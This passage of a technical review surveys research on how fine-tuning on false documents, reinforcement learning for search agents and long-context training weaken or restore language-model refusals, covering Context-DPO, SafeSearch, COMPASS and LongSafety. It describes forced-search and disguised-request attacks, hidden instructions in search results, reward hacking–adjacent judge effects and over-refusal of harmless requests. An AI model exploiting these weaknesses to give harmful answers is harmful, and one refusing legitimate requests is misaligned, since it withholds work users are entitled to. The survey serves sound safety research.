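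Ju and colleagues did not train a model on their data. But their dataset includes both the original and the altered version of each passage, so a researcher could use it to compare training on true and false documents.

### Preferring the false answer

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimization to train models on false documents. They took facts about well-known people and places, such as the English footballer Bobby Moore, from the database Wikidata. They had GPT-4 write short descriptions containing those facts, then replaced some of the facts with false ones.

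| Part of the preference pair | Content |
|---|---|
| Document | Moore is American, and the president of the United States is Željko Komšić (in reality a Bosnian politician) |
| Question | Who is head of state of the country of which Moore is a citizen? |
| Chosen answer, $y_w$ | A short chain of reasoning that ends with Željko Komšić |
| Rejected answer, $y_l$ | The same kind of reasoning from the true facts, ending with Charles III |

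The loss is the one given earlier for DPO, with the document and question together as the prompt $x$. Suppose that the original model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −12 and the rejected one −8, so that it strongly prefers the true answer. The loss starts at 0.69, as in the earlier example. Let $\beta$ be 0.5, the value in the 2026 audit, which also trained on Bi and colleagues' pairs. If training moves the two log-probabilities to −11 and −9, then

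$$-\log \sigma\big(0.5\,[1-(-1)]\big) = -\log \sigma(1) \approx 0.31$$

The loss has more than halved, but the model still assigns the true answer about seven times the probability of the false one. If training continues until the values are −9 and −11, the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(3) \approx 0.05$ and the false answer becomes more likely than the true one. A falling loss therefore doesn't prove that a model follows its documents, so a developer has to test this separately.

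Bi and colleagues tested the trained models on ConFiQA, a benchmark they built. The table shows the share of answers that followed the false document, for questions that need one false fact and questions that need a chain of several.

| Answers that followed the document | One false fact: original | One false fact: SFT | One false fact: DPO | Several: original | Several: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
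| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 61.5% | 63.2% | 92.3% | 38.8% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8% | 36.9% | 69.7% | 21.7% | 48.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% | 39.4% | 78.6% | 14.1% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0% | 24.8% | 74.3% | 10.0% | 54.9% |

The gains carried over to altered passages from Natural Questions, where the trained models followed the document in 89% to 98% of cases. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone produced almost no gain. Bi and colleagues concluded that supervised fine-tuning cannot teach faithfulness well. But Wu and colleagues got large gains from supervised training on true documents, so Bi and colleagues' weak result may come from their training settings or from the conflict between the documents and what the models had already learned.

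Researchers have since applied reinforcement learning to the same goal. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025), for example, raised Llama-3-8B's score on a set of Chinese document questions from 80.1% to 88.2%.

### Side effects of training on false documents

Bi and colleagues checked whether their models had become less truthful in general by testing them on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, without supplying any documents. Scores on its main measure changed by −2.0 to +0.6 points. The models had learned to repeat false documents but lost little of their ability to pick out true answers without a document.

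A second test measured whether the effect transferred to user instructions. Each prompt contained an instruction to accept a changed fact, followed by a question that depended on it. With five worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 67.9% before training to 82.5% after, and the other three models also improved. Training on false passages had therefore also made the models more likely to accept false statements from an instruction. Neither test included harmful requests.

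In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) found that models can learn to follow the prompt too broadly. They asked models, for example, which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer, a model has to accept the false premise but still remember that the tower is in Paris.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 such examples with written reasoning, using yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. When the premise added new information, accuracy rose from between 60% and 75% to about 90%. When it contradicted what the model knew, accuracy started near the 50% expected from guessing and barely improved. With irrelevant premises, the same kind of training helped GPT-4o but made Llama-3.1-8B worse.

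To find out why, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial set of facts, then fine-tuned them on false premises, with a balanced mix of premises relevant and irrelevant to the question. The models first learned to repeat whatever name the premise contained, and they never became good at ignoring irrelevant premises despite the balanced data. A control task that changed only the answer format reached 100% accuracy, so fine-tuning in general was not the problem. Including false premises from the start of training, rather than adding them afterwards, did work.

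Lee and colleagues' model learned to ignore a fake document, so training on documents doesn't always make a model copy them indiscriminately. But their examples always contained a true document the model could use instead.

### The deference argument

Training a model to follow false documents rewards it for setting aside what it knows when the prompt contradicts that knowledge. Sticking to that knowledge and refusing a harmful request are both ways of resisting the prompt. If both come from one general tendency, training a model to defer to documents would also make it more likely to comply with harmful requests.

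Some of the evidence above fits this argument. What Bi and colleagues' models learned from passages carried over to instructions, which suggests that the learned behavior is broader than reading documents. Yamin and colleagues' small models learned to copy from the prompt whether or not copying made sense.

Chat training also seems to make models more resistant to supplied documents. In Bi and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o followed a single false fact only 12% of the time, far less often than the older Llama-2-7B. Yamin and colleagues suspect that factuality and safety training make models rely on their existing knowledge, and *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) also attributes lost faithfulness to alignment training. If safety training causes some of this resistance, removing the resistance might also make models less safe.

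*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on synthetic data that was acceptable in its original context gave unsafe answers elsewhere. Checking each training example for harmful content may therefore not be enough to prevent this. Training on false documents is similar, because repeating a false claim is correct only when the task calls for it.

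The opposing account is that models learn a narrow skill that they use only when a prompt resembles the training prompts. The TruthfulQA scores support this, because general deference should have made the models more likely to accept the test's false options. The 2026 audit also supports it, concluding that the gains come from mechanisms the model already had. If training only makes a model more likely to use its existing ability to read documents, it need not change how the model judges requests. The audit's evidence is indirect, however, because the same mechanisms could also play a part in refusals.

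A narrow skill could still be dangerous. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called the model malicious and evil. Earlier work had found that training with such a prompt reduces misbehavior in standard tests, but the models still misbehaved under other, harmless system prompts. Unlike grounding data, the training data was harmful, but the result is another reason to test with documents in the prompt.

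A third possibility is that false documents weaken refusals simply because the answers they call for are new to the model, as Fraser and colleagues' experiment with self-generated answers suggested.

No published study appears to have measured refusals after training on false documents, so it is unclear which of these accounts is right. Comparing a model trained on false documents with one trained on true ones would not settle the question, because deference and newness both predict that false documents weaken refusals more. Tests with different prompts would distinguish the accounts better. The predictions in the table are inferences.

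| Test after training on false documents | General deference | Narrow skill | New content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request without documents | More harmful answers | No change | More harmful answers |
| Harmful request with documents in the training layout | More harmful answers | Possibly more | More harmful answers |
| The same documents in an unfamiliar layout | More harmful answers | Little change | More harmful answers |
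| Harmful request with a document that forbids answering | More refusals | More refusals, in the training layout only | Fewer refusals |

The last row is the most informative because it is the only one where the deference and newness explanations predict opposite results. A model that defers to its documents should obey a document that forbids an answer, while a model with damaged refusals should be more likely to answer anyway. The third row distinguishes both explanations from the possibility that the model learned only a narrow skill.

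A model with better reading comprehension will also find harmful answers more easily, which could be mistaken for deference to the documents. A suitable control would be a copy trained on true documents until its reading comprehension is equally good.

The first measurement requires no new training for truthful documents, because Lee and colleagues have published 20 checkpoints of their fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Meta has published the original. Anyone with a set of harmful questions and matching documents could test the original and fine-tuned versions on those questions, with and without the documents.

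## Reinforcement learning for search and question answering

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO give a model answers to learn from, while reinforcement learning gives it questions and a rule for scoring its attempts. Developers use reinforcement learning to train search agents, which write search queries, read the results and can search again before answering. Yang and colleagues tested the same chat models before and after such training. The trained models still refused under ordinary prompting, but they were less safe when they had to search before they could refuse.

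### The training loop

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on harmless questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions need facts from more than one article. In each attempt, the model reasons in writing and sends a query, a search program returns passages, and the model either searches again or answers. When asked who won the 2018 presidential election in the country where a certain politician's party operates, the trained Qwen model searched for the politician, found that his party was Mexican, and then searched for the election.

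A program scores each attempt after it ends.

| Result of the attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, valid format | 1.0 |
| Correct answer, invalid format | 0.8 |
| Wrong answer, valid format, correct answer in the retrieved passages | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer, valid format, correct answer not retrieved | 0.2 |
| Wrong answer, invalid format | 0.1 |
| No answer, invalid format | 0 |

An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer, apart from trivial differences. A valid format must include a search, so a model that answers correctly from memory loses part of the reward. The reward does not depend on whether a query or answer is harmful.

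Yang and colleagues used two algorithms to turn rewards into weight changes. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward and strengthens choices that lead to more than it predicted. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares several attempts at the same question, five in this case. Attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

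and training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely. If the five rewards are 1.0, 1.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.42. The two correct attempts get advantages of about 1.19, and the other three get −0.48, −0.72 and −1.19. Both algorithms leave the retrieved passages out of the update, so the model learns to write queries and answers but not to reproduce documents.

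### Ordinary prompting and forced searches

The harmful test requests were single sentences from four publicly available safety tests, including AdvBench and HarmBench. A judge model gave three scores, which Yang and colleagues converted to a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. The refusal score measured how fully the model declined, the answer score measured how free the answer was of harmful content, and the query score measured how harmless the searches were. The judge's scores correlated well with those of human raters, but the humans scored the same answers 5 points lower on average.

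The table gives results for the two smaller models. "Search first" means the researchers made the model search before it could refuse. For the trained models, that column shows the lowest score with a single forced search.

| Safety score | Original, ordinary prompt | Trained, ordinary prompt | Original, search first | Trained, search first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, refusal | 91.8 | 92.5 | 75.3 | 71.5 |
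| Qwen-2.5-7B, answers | 92.5 | 89.5 | 74.8 | 64.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, queries | not given | 72.3 | 37.0 | 22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, refusal | 96.2 | 97.1 | 79.2 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, answers | 96.9 | 96.2 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, queries | not given | 41.3 | 22.5 | 12.6 |

With ordinary prompts and a local collection of documents to search, the trained models refused about as firmly as the originals. With web search, Qwen's refusal score was somewhat lower after training (91.1 against 95.8). The refusals evidently come from the earlier chat training, because models given the same reinforcement learning without that chat training scored only 38.5 (Qwen) and 31.0 (Llama).

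After refusing, a trained model often, but not always, searched for something harmless, such as how to prevent the harm in question. Qwen-2.5-14B had a refusal score of 94.5 under ordinary prompting, but its queries scored only 22.8, which a developer who graded only its refusals would have missed.

When the models had to search first, query safety fell by up to 68.6% for Qwen and 69.6% for Llama. The paper's summary describes these drops as relative to the original models, but the percentages match the drop in the trained models' scores when a search was forced. Qwen's score fell from 72.3 to 22.7, and Llama's fell from 37.5 to 11.4 with web search.

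These percentages overstate the effect of training, because the original models also wrote unsafe queries when they had to search first. The last two columns of the table differ by 14 points for Qwen's queries and 10 for Llama's, by 10 and 7 points for answers, and by about 4 and 5 for refusal. Even these gaps may be too large, since they are measured from the trained models' lowest scores to a single result for each original. The original models' results also come from a separate experiment in the same paper, so the comparison is approximate.

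Yang and colleagues trained each configuration only once, but their results were consistent across 16 configurations, which combined four models, two algorithms and two kinds of search. Qwen-2.5-32B, for example, had an answer score of 97.8 under ordinary prompting and 85.5 when it had to search first.

### The search-safety direction

Yang and colleagues also tested copies of the models saved during training. Over 200 steps, the models answered more questions correctly, but their forced searches became more harmful. To find out why, they compared the original model's hidden states at the start of harmful and harmless queries and used the average difference as a direction, much like the refusal directions in earlier sections. By step 200, the trained models' hidden states lay about 2.5 times as far toward the harmful end as the original models' did.

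Moving the hidden states along this direction changed the queries, which is stronger evidence that the direction matters than the drift alone. When the researchers pushed the original Qwen model's states toward the safe end during forced searches, its query score rose from 36.1 to 64.5, and many of its queries now asked about the legal or ethical consequences of the harmful act. Llama's score rose from 27.6 to 54.5. Pushing the states the other way made the queries less safe.

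Qwen's most effective direction was nearly perpendicular to its refusal direction, so the model seems to represent what to search for separately from whether to refuse. That would explain how training could damage one while leaving the other almost intact.

The researchers then added a penalty to the reward. During training, a frozen copy of the original model reads each attempt up to the point where a query begins. Its hidden state $h$ there is compared with the harmful search direction $d$, both scaled to length 1, and the reward becomes

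$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda \max(0,\ h \cdot d)$$

with $\lambda = 16$. Only about 10% of Qwen's harmless training queries and 14% of Llama's fell on the harmful side, with an average projection of about 0.04. At that value, the penalty is $16 \times 0.04 = 0.64$, so a correct answer in a valid format earns 0.36 instead of 1. An attempt on the safe side loses nothing. The model can thus learn to avoid the harmful side without seeing a harmful request.

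With the penalty, query scores under forced search were 39.7 for Qwen and 24.8 for Llama, slightly above the original models' 37.0 and 22.5. Answer scores were 74.3 and 82.3, compared with 74.8 and 78.1 originally. Llama's refusal score was about 4 points lower than the original's. Accuracy on questions changed little, and the penalty increased the compute used per step by only 0.3%. Adding 8,000 harmful requests to the training data did not improve the results further.

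The penalty undoes the effect of training but not the effect of the forced search, so most queries remain unsafe. The control experiment is also weak. Yang and colleagues replaced the direction with a random one and found no improvement, but no training query had a positive projection on the random direction, so the penalty was always zero. The experiment therefore does not show whether a nonzero penalty on another direction would also have helped.

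### Why search may differ from math

Other research suggests that reinforcement learning disturbs a model's existing behavior less than supervised fine-tuning does. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning tends to pick solutions close to the original model. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic, with two safety datasets among the tests for forgetting. Reinforcement learning reached similar or better accuracy on most tasks and caused little forgetting, which the paper attributes to the model learning from its own current answers. Supervised training on answers from the original model still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but generating new answers at the start of each epoch greatly reduced it.

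Supervised training of agents looks riskier. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that training on seemingly harmless agent data made models less likely to refuse harmful tasks.

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) tested refusals directly in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. After reinforcement learning on math or code, Qwen models gave harmful answers 3.2 percentage points less often on average. Two models with supervised training on math gave harmful answers 24.8 points more often. The comparison is imperfect because the supervised models learned from different data.

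The average also does not show that results differed between kinds of model. Much of the improvement came from a math model that initially gave harmful answers 62.6% of the time on the largest test. On the same test, all three chat models gave harmful answers slightly to moderately more often after reinforcement learning. The clearest rise was in a 32-billion-parameter model, from 9.9% to 15.7% of 1,000 requests.

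Cho and colleagues also derived a limit on how much safety can change. Let $s$ be the probability that a particular way of responding is safe, $g$ the probability that it earns the reward, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With $w = e^{g/\beta}$, the best possible policy satisfies

$$|\text{change in safety}| \le \frac{|\text{Cov}(s, w)|}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

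where the covariance and average are over the original model's responses. If reward and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

That condition is plausible for math but less so for search. Suppose a model searches on 40% of harmful requests and answers safely in 60% of those cases, but answers safely in 90% of the others. Overall, 78% of its answers are safe. If training triples the odds of searching, the model will search 67% of the time and answer safely 70% of the time. The formula gives the same 8-point drop, $0.144 / 1.8 = 0.08$. The theorem covers only prompts that the training rewards, so this invented example assumes that increased searching carries over to harmful requests.

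### SafeSearch and its joint reward

In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found evidence of that habit. Training Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO on harmless questions made it search more often in response to harmful requests, and more of its queries were unsafe. Across the agents they tested, unsafe searches were associated with harmful answers.

The harmful requests came from three sets. The Redteaming Resistance Benchmark (RRB) and StrongREJECT contain mostly plain requests, while the requests in WildTeaming are disguised, for example as role-play. The table shows the share of answers that were harmful.

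| Qwen-2.5-7B as a search agent | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.1% | 27.3% | 83.9% |
| Question reward only, PPO | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% |
| Question reward only, GRPO | 23.0% | 20.0% | 78.8% |
| Joint reward, PPO | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Joint reward, GRPO | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Unlike Yang and colleagues, they found that PPO training made ordinary answers more harmful, while GRPO made them less so. The PPO increase in the 7-billion-parameter model is uncertain, because it was only 2.5 points on RRB and 5.2 points on StrongREJECT when the judge was Claude Sonnet 4, which agreed with human labels more often than the original judge. The evidence is stronger for the 3-billion-parameter model, whose harmful rate on RRB rose from 39.8% to 51.4% after PPO.

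SafeSearch adds 12,204 harmful requests from WildTeaming to 79,168 ordinary questions, so it is a form of safety data mixing. Instead of supplying safe answers to copy, it scores the model's own. Ordinary questions earn a reward for an exact match. For harmful requests with well-formatted responses, the reward is

$$r_{\text{safety}} = 0.5\Big[r_{\text{final}} + 0.01 \sum_{t=1}^{3} 0.9^{\,t-1}\, v(q_t)\Big]$$

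where $r_{\text{final}}$ is −1.5 for an unsafe answer and a helpfulness score from 1 to 4 for a safe one. The value $v(q_t)$ is 1 if query $t$ is safe and −3.5 if it is unsafe. If the model doesn't search, the sum is zero.

Excluding the query term, the reward is −0.75 for a harmful answer, 0.5 for a flat refusal, and 1.5 for a safe answer with useful alternatives. This encourages the model to do more than refuse, as does the GPT-5 reward that Yuan and colleagues describe. The penalty for an unsafe first query is only 0.0175, but it is applied at the query itself rather than at the end of the response. Without the query term, the PPO model's harmful rate rose from 2.2% to 8.9% on RRB and from 0.2% to 5.8% on StrongREJECT.

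The joint reward did not reduce the PPO model's question-answering accuracy, which matched that of the model trained on questions alone on TriviaQA (54.9%) and was slightly higher on HotpotQA (39.8% against 38.3%). The smaller model was harder to make safe, and after the same training its harmful rates were 14.3% on RRB and 48.9% on WildTeaming.

The very low rates in the table are probably too low, because the same judge model supplied the training reward and graded the test answers. When Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers, the PPO model's rates were 7.2%, 5.9% and 15.7%, still far below those before training. Part of the improvement came from searching less. On RRB, the trained model ran searches on 21.8% of harmful requests, compared with 72.8% when it had learned from questions alone.

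Over-refusal rose as well. In a test with 300 harmless requests, the refusal rate was 5.4% before training, 1.0% after training on questions alone, 12.1% after training with the joint reward, and 27.3% when the reward ignored helpfulness. The helpfulness score prevented much of the over-refusal, but not all.

A different project with the same name, *SafeSearch* (2025), generates tests with unreliable search results, such as pages containing misinformation or hidden instructions. It reports that reminding agents to be careful offers limited protection.

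### COMPASS and intermediate steps

Rewarding a model for its queries and final answers gives no direct signal about how it uses the documents in between. *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides a search agent's work into three kinds of step: writing a query, extracting evidence from the results, and answering. It trains the model on examples of all three.

To build the safety examples, a program explores many sequences of steps for a harmful request, and a judge model estimates how risky each step is. When a sequence ends in a harmful answer, the program picks the first risky step, the next step and the final answer. The original model then writes a safer replacement for each. Each replacement becomes the chosen response in a DPO pair, and the text it replaces becomes the rejected one. The program also uses some risky steps from sequences that ended safely.

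COMPASS trains a model first on supervised examples of the search format and then with DPO, so it is an alternative to reinforcement learning. It uses 8,000 ordinary questions and 2,000 harmful requests. Shen and colleagues compared it with their own runs of SafeSearch and of Search-R1, a common reinforcement learning recipe that rewards only correct answers and valid format. The table averages harmful rates over the same three safety tests and accuracy over three question sets.

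| Search agent | Qwen-2.5-7B, harmful | Qwen-2.5-7B, accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.1% | 28.4% | 27.3% | 30.1% |
| Search-R1 | 57.8% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 31.1% |
| SafeSearch | 20.0% | 33.1% | 24.8% | 31.2% |
| COMPASS | 18.0% | 35.3% | 14.6% | 34.1% |

The Llama result for Search-R1 is strong evidence that refusals do not always survive this training under ordinary prompting. The harmful rate on RRB alone tripled, from 16.4% to 49.1%. Yang and colleagues found no comparable change in the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, but they used different requests, a different judge and a slightly different reward.

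SafeSearch performed much worse here than in its developers' tests, where the average harmful rate for Qwen was below 2%. The judge here was GPT-4o-mini, not the model that had supplied the reward, which may explain part of the gap. On Llama, SafeSearch lowered the average only because it helped with the disguised requests in WildTeaming. Its harmful rate rose from 16.4% before training to 18.6% on RRB, and from 10.2% to 19.8% on StrongREJECT. COMPASS lowered the harmful rate on all three benchmarks.

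With Qwen, the difference between COMPASS and SafeSearch is small, but COMPASS also did better when Qwen3-Max (24.9% against 29.2%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (27.8% against 31.7%) judged the answers. COMPASS took about 22 GPU hours, compared with 175 for SafeSearch.

Two simpler versions show what the intermediate steps contribute. Supervised training on the safer replacements alone gave Qwen an average harmful rate of about 13%, lower than with full COMPASS, but reduced its TriviaQA accuracy from 45.4% to 32.6%. DPO on final answers alone gave a harmful rate of about 26% and TriviaQA accuracy of 40.6%. Correcting intermediate steps therefore seems to help mainly by combining safety with accuracy. Shen and colleagues did not report how often their models refuse harmless requests, so COMPASS may have the same drawback as SafeSearch.

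Yang and colleagues' penalty needs no harmful requests or judge model during training, but it only restores a model's original level of safety. SafeSearch and COMPASS can make a model safer than it was before training, but they need harmful requests and another model's judgments. No study has compared all three on the same test.

Other training methods cover more aspects of an agent's behavior. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a method that turns an agent's own failures into corrected examples, then filters them for security, usefulness, over-refusal and valid steps. Another method trains an agent to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. These methods mostly concern agents that use structured tools, so they are less relevant to answering from documents.

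### Models that only read supplied documents

A model that only reads supplied documents writes no search queries, so part of the damage Yang and colleagues found cannot occur in it. But it also cannot avoid documents by refusing before a search, so it resembles a model that has to search first, and the reassuring results from ordinary prompting may not apply to it. The two still differ, because a model that has just written a harmful query has already begun to help with the request.

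The SafeSearch experiments include an untrained version that always receives documents retrieved with the user's request as the query. With Qwen-2.5-7B, this version gave harmful answers to 44.3% of RRB requests, compared with 29.1% for the untrained agent, which could choose not to search. Neither Zhan and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues tested their trained models this way, although doing so would have shown whether the training changes what a model does with documents it didn't search for.

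Filtering out unsafe documents is unlikely to be enough. When Zhan and colleagues removed them from the search results of the PPO model trained on questions alone, its harmful rate on RRB fell only from 32.4% to 31.7%. Some of the model's harmful answers followed searches that returned only safe documents.

The rest of the evidence applies only partly when a developer rewards a model for correct answers from supplied documents without giving it a search tool. If learning from its own attempts protects existing behavior, this training should do less damage than supervised training on the same questions. Removing the reward for searching would also remove one reason the model might start complying. Both points are inferences, and a reward that always favors answering over abstaining could still weaken refusals.

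SafeSearch's score for final answers is the easiest part to reuse because it doesn't require a search tool. Without the query term, it still reduced harmful answers on RRB to 8.9%, though the model in that test could decide whether to search. Yang and colleagues' penalty would need a new direction, perhaps measured where the answer begins, and nobody appears to have tested one.

The evidence-extraction step in COMPASS is the closest match to reading supplied documents. If the retrieved text contains harmful material, the safer replacement names the risk and then reports no relevant evidence. This trains the model to abstain even when the harmful document contains the answer. Evidence extraction makes up only a fifth of the training examples, and Shen and colleagues did not test its effect separately.

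## Adding safety data to long-document training

Most of the safety data in the earlier experiments consists of requests without documents, although COMPASS includes retrieved text in its safety examples. Two studies, both titled *LongSafety*, examine safety when the prompt contains a long text. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a training dataset and compared it with ordinary safety data. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a test for existing models and did no training.

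### Context length and safety

Lu and colleagues had annotators find web pages on subjects such as fraud and self-harm and write, for each text, an instruction that might elicit a harmful response. The 1,543 texts average 5,424 words. Sixteen models received each text in two prompts, one with the instruction before the text and one with it after, and a case counted as safe only if both responses were safe. The share of safe cases fell from 74.2% with the instruction alone to 13.4% with the text for Llama-3.1-8B, from 73.7% to 40.4% for GPT-4o, and from 89.9% to 77.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

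These figures overstate the drop, because a model had to give two safe responses with the text but only one without it. At most $13.4 + 86.6/2 = 56.7\%$ of Llama's individual responses with the text were safe, which assumes that exactly one of the two was safe in every remaining case. Its drop was therefore at least 17 points. By the same calculation, Claude 3.5 Haiku's drop could have been as small as 1 point.

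To study the effect of text length, Lu and colleagues took 200 instructions with texts of more than 8,000 words. They cut each text into 100-word passages, had GPT-4o mini rate how relevant each passage was to the harmful subject, and joined the most relevant ones into texts of increasing length. GPT-4o's safety rate dropped sharply between no text and about 500 words, then changed little, while the Llama 3.1 models kept getting less safe as the text grew. Five hundred words is a few retrieved paragraphs, so an ordinary retrieval prompt may be long enough to produce most of the effect in a model like GPT-4o.

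The longer texts also contained more relevant passages, so this test does not isolate length. Another test held length constant and replaced the relevant text with irrelevant text or random words. All four models tested were least safe with the relevant text, but the Llama models' safety depended much less on the content. Length alone therefore seems to matter more for Llama than for GPT-4o. But Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that Llama-3.1-8B was safest with random documents, though they asked only for specific information, which a random document cannot supply.

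Newer models are generally better at staying safe in long contexts when the harmful request is explicit. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on such requests placed inside long texts. The average safety rate was 100% without added text and 95% at 64,000 tokens, although Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%.

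*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) found less consistent results for models working as agents with tools. The study added up to 200,000 tokens of random text to each task. GPT-5 kept refusing most harmful tasks, while GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. However, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell by half, so some of the added refusals may reflect worse overall performance rather than safer behavior. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% of harmful tasks without the added text. With it, the rate fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but to half the original rate according to the main text.

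### The LongSafety training data

Huang and colleagues' dataset contains about 17,000 examples, averaging 40,900 tokens. Each example has a long text, a question and a safe answer. The dataset covers eight tasks of three kinds.

| Where the harm lies | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|
| In the question, with a harmless text | A question that invites a harmful answer, with Wikipedia introductions on its keywords; a request for reasons to hate a political cause, with an article about it |
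| In part of the text | A harmful statement hidden in a long text, with a question about that statement |
| In the whole text | Up to 200 conversations in which an assistant behaves badly, followed by a new request |

The task with Wikipedia introductions is the closest to retrieval-grounded question answering. To build it, Huang and colleagues had a model extract keywords from existing safety questions, then added the matching introductions to the prompt. The safe answers came from the original datasets.

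They trained six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on this data. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on equal parts of safety data and LongAlign, a general set of instructions with long texts. The safety half came from one of four sources: HH-RLHF (conversations that Anthropic collected), BeaverTails, LongSafety, or a short version of LongSafety. The short version is the most useful control because it keeps the same questions and answers but removes the long texts.

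The table shows scores out of 100, where higher is better. The short-prompt safety score is the average of two existing tests. The ability scores come from general tests with and without long texts.

| Model and training data | Safety, long texts | Safety, short prompts | Ability, long texts | Ability, short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.2 | 41.1 | 35.2 | 58.4 |
| LongAlign and HH-RLHF | 44.7 | 43.9 | 37.1 | 58.5 |
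| LongAlign and BeaverTails | 46.4 | 39.4 | 37.9 | 58.9 |
| LongAlign and short LongSafety | 50.4 | 44.2 | 38.4 | 63.1 |
| LongAlign and full LongSafety | 54.5 | 54.7 | 37.8 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 51.4 | 33.6 | 33.8 | 61.3 |
| LongAlign and HH-RLHF | 52.3 | 43.7 | 34.7 | 61.3 |
| LongAlign and BeaverTails | 50.8 | 37.9 | 34.9 | 64.4 |
| LongAlign and short LongSafety | 59.1 | 45.2 | 35.1 | 62.9 |
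| LongAlign and full LongSafety | 63.7 | 55.5 | 39.4 | 60.8 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that combining short safety data with long task data does not make a model safe with long texts, but their results support a weaker claim. The two ordinary safety datasets did little, but the short version of LongSafety produced more than 60% of the full version's gain over the original model. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the choice of questions and answers. The poor result for BeaverTails may also reflect the noisy answers that Zhang and colleagues found in it.

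The long texts added another 4.1 points for Llama and 4.6 for Qwen. With 1,000 test questions, chance alone could produce a gap of about 4 points in either model, but both gaps are in the same direction. The control is also imperfect, because when the harm lies in the text, removing the text can leave a question that makes no sense. For example, one test question asks what crimes "Devil" has committed, which nobody can answer without the text.

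The difference was larger on short prompts. On a test of harmful requests disguised with known attack methods, the full version scored 33.7 for Llama and 35.7 for Qwen, compared with 13.8 and 14.7 for the short version. Training a model to refuse after pages of misleading text may help it resist disguised requests in general. The examples with many bad conversations probably contribute, because the short version keeps only the final conversation.

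Huang and colleagues did not report results for LongAlign alone, so their experiment cannot show whether training on long texts weakens refusals, or how much of each gain comes from LongAlign. Safety data also made up half of each mix, far more than the 1% that Zhang and colleagues used with short tasks. The learning rate was $3 \times 10^{-6}$, about a seventh of the rate at which Eiras and colleagues found no loss of refusals.

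### Unseen tasks and longer inputs

Training on LongSafety without LongAlign raised the long-text safety scores of all six models by 3 to 15 points. The average gain was about 12 points on task types absent from the training data but only about 1 point on types included in it, where Llama-3.2-3B's score fell from 53.9 to 49.6. The gains probably differed because several of the included types test reading or knowledge, such as answering medical exam questions or picking out crimes from a long text. Many of the unseen tasks ask for something harmful, such as how a character in a crime novel could kill someone and escape the law, so a model can score well on them by refusing more.

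The gains also held when Huang and colleagues raised the limit on test inputs from 32,000 tokens, the maximum in training, to 64,000 and 128,000. At the highest limit, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 49.6 to 64.6 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 49.3 to 50.7. But the average test input has only 41,900 tokens, so many inputs must have been the same under both higher limits. The results are therefore only weak evidence about texts that are actually 128,000 tokens long.

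All the long-text safety scores come from multiple-choice questions. A model typically chooses among an irrelevant answer, a harmful answer, a harmful answer with a warning, and a safe answer or refusal. Lu and colleagues object that this format cannot fully measure the safety of what a model writes. A model could learn to recognize a refusal in a list without becoming less likely to write a harmful answer.

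The test can also reward over-refusal. In one example, a user who claims to be a cybersecurity analyst asks about common hacking techniques. The original Llama-3.1-8B chose an answer that named well-known methods and warned against them, while the trained version chose a flat refusal and received credit. Many security professionals would consider the original answer acceptable. Huang and colleagues' general ability tests would not detect refusals of harmless requests like this one.

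Instructions in the prompt can also make models much safer. Lu and colleagues tried two existing safety prompts on Llama-3.1-8B with long texts, and its safety rate rose from 13.4% to 60.2% with one and 84.4% with the other. They did not report over-refusal either, but a developer should compare any safety data with prompting, which requires no training.

### What a document adds to a safety example

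The following invented example shows the same request in both forms.

| | Short form | With a document |
|---|---|---|
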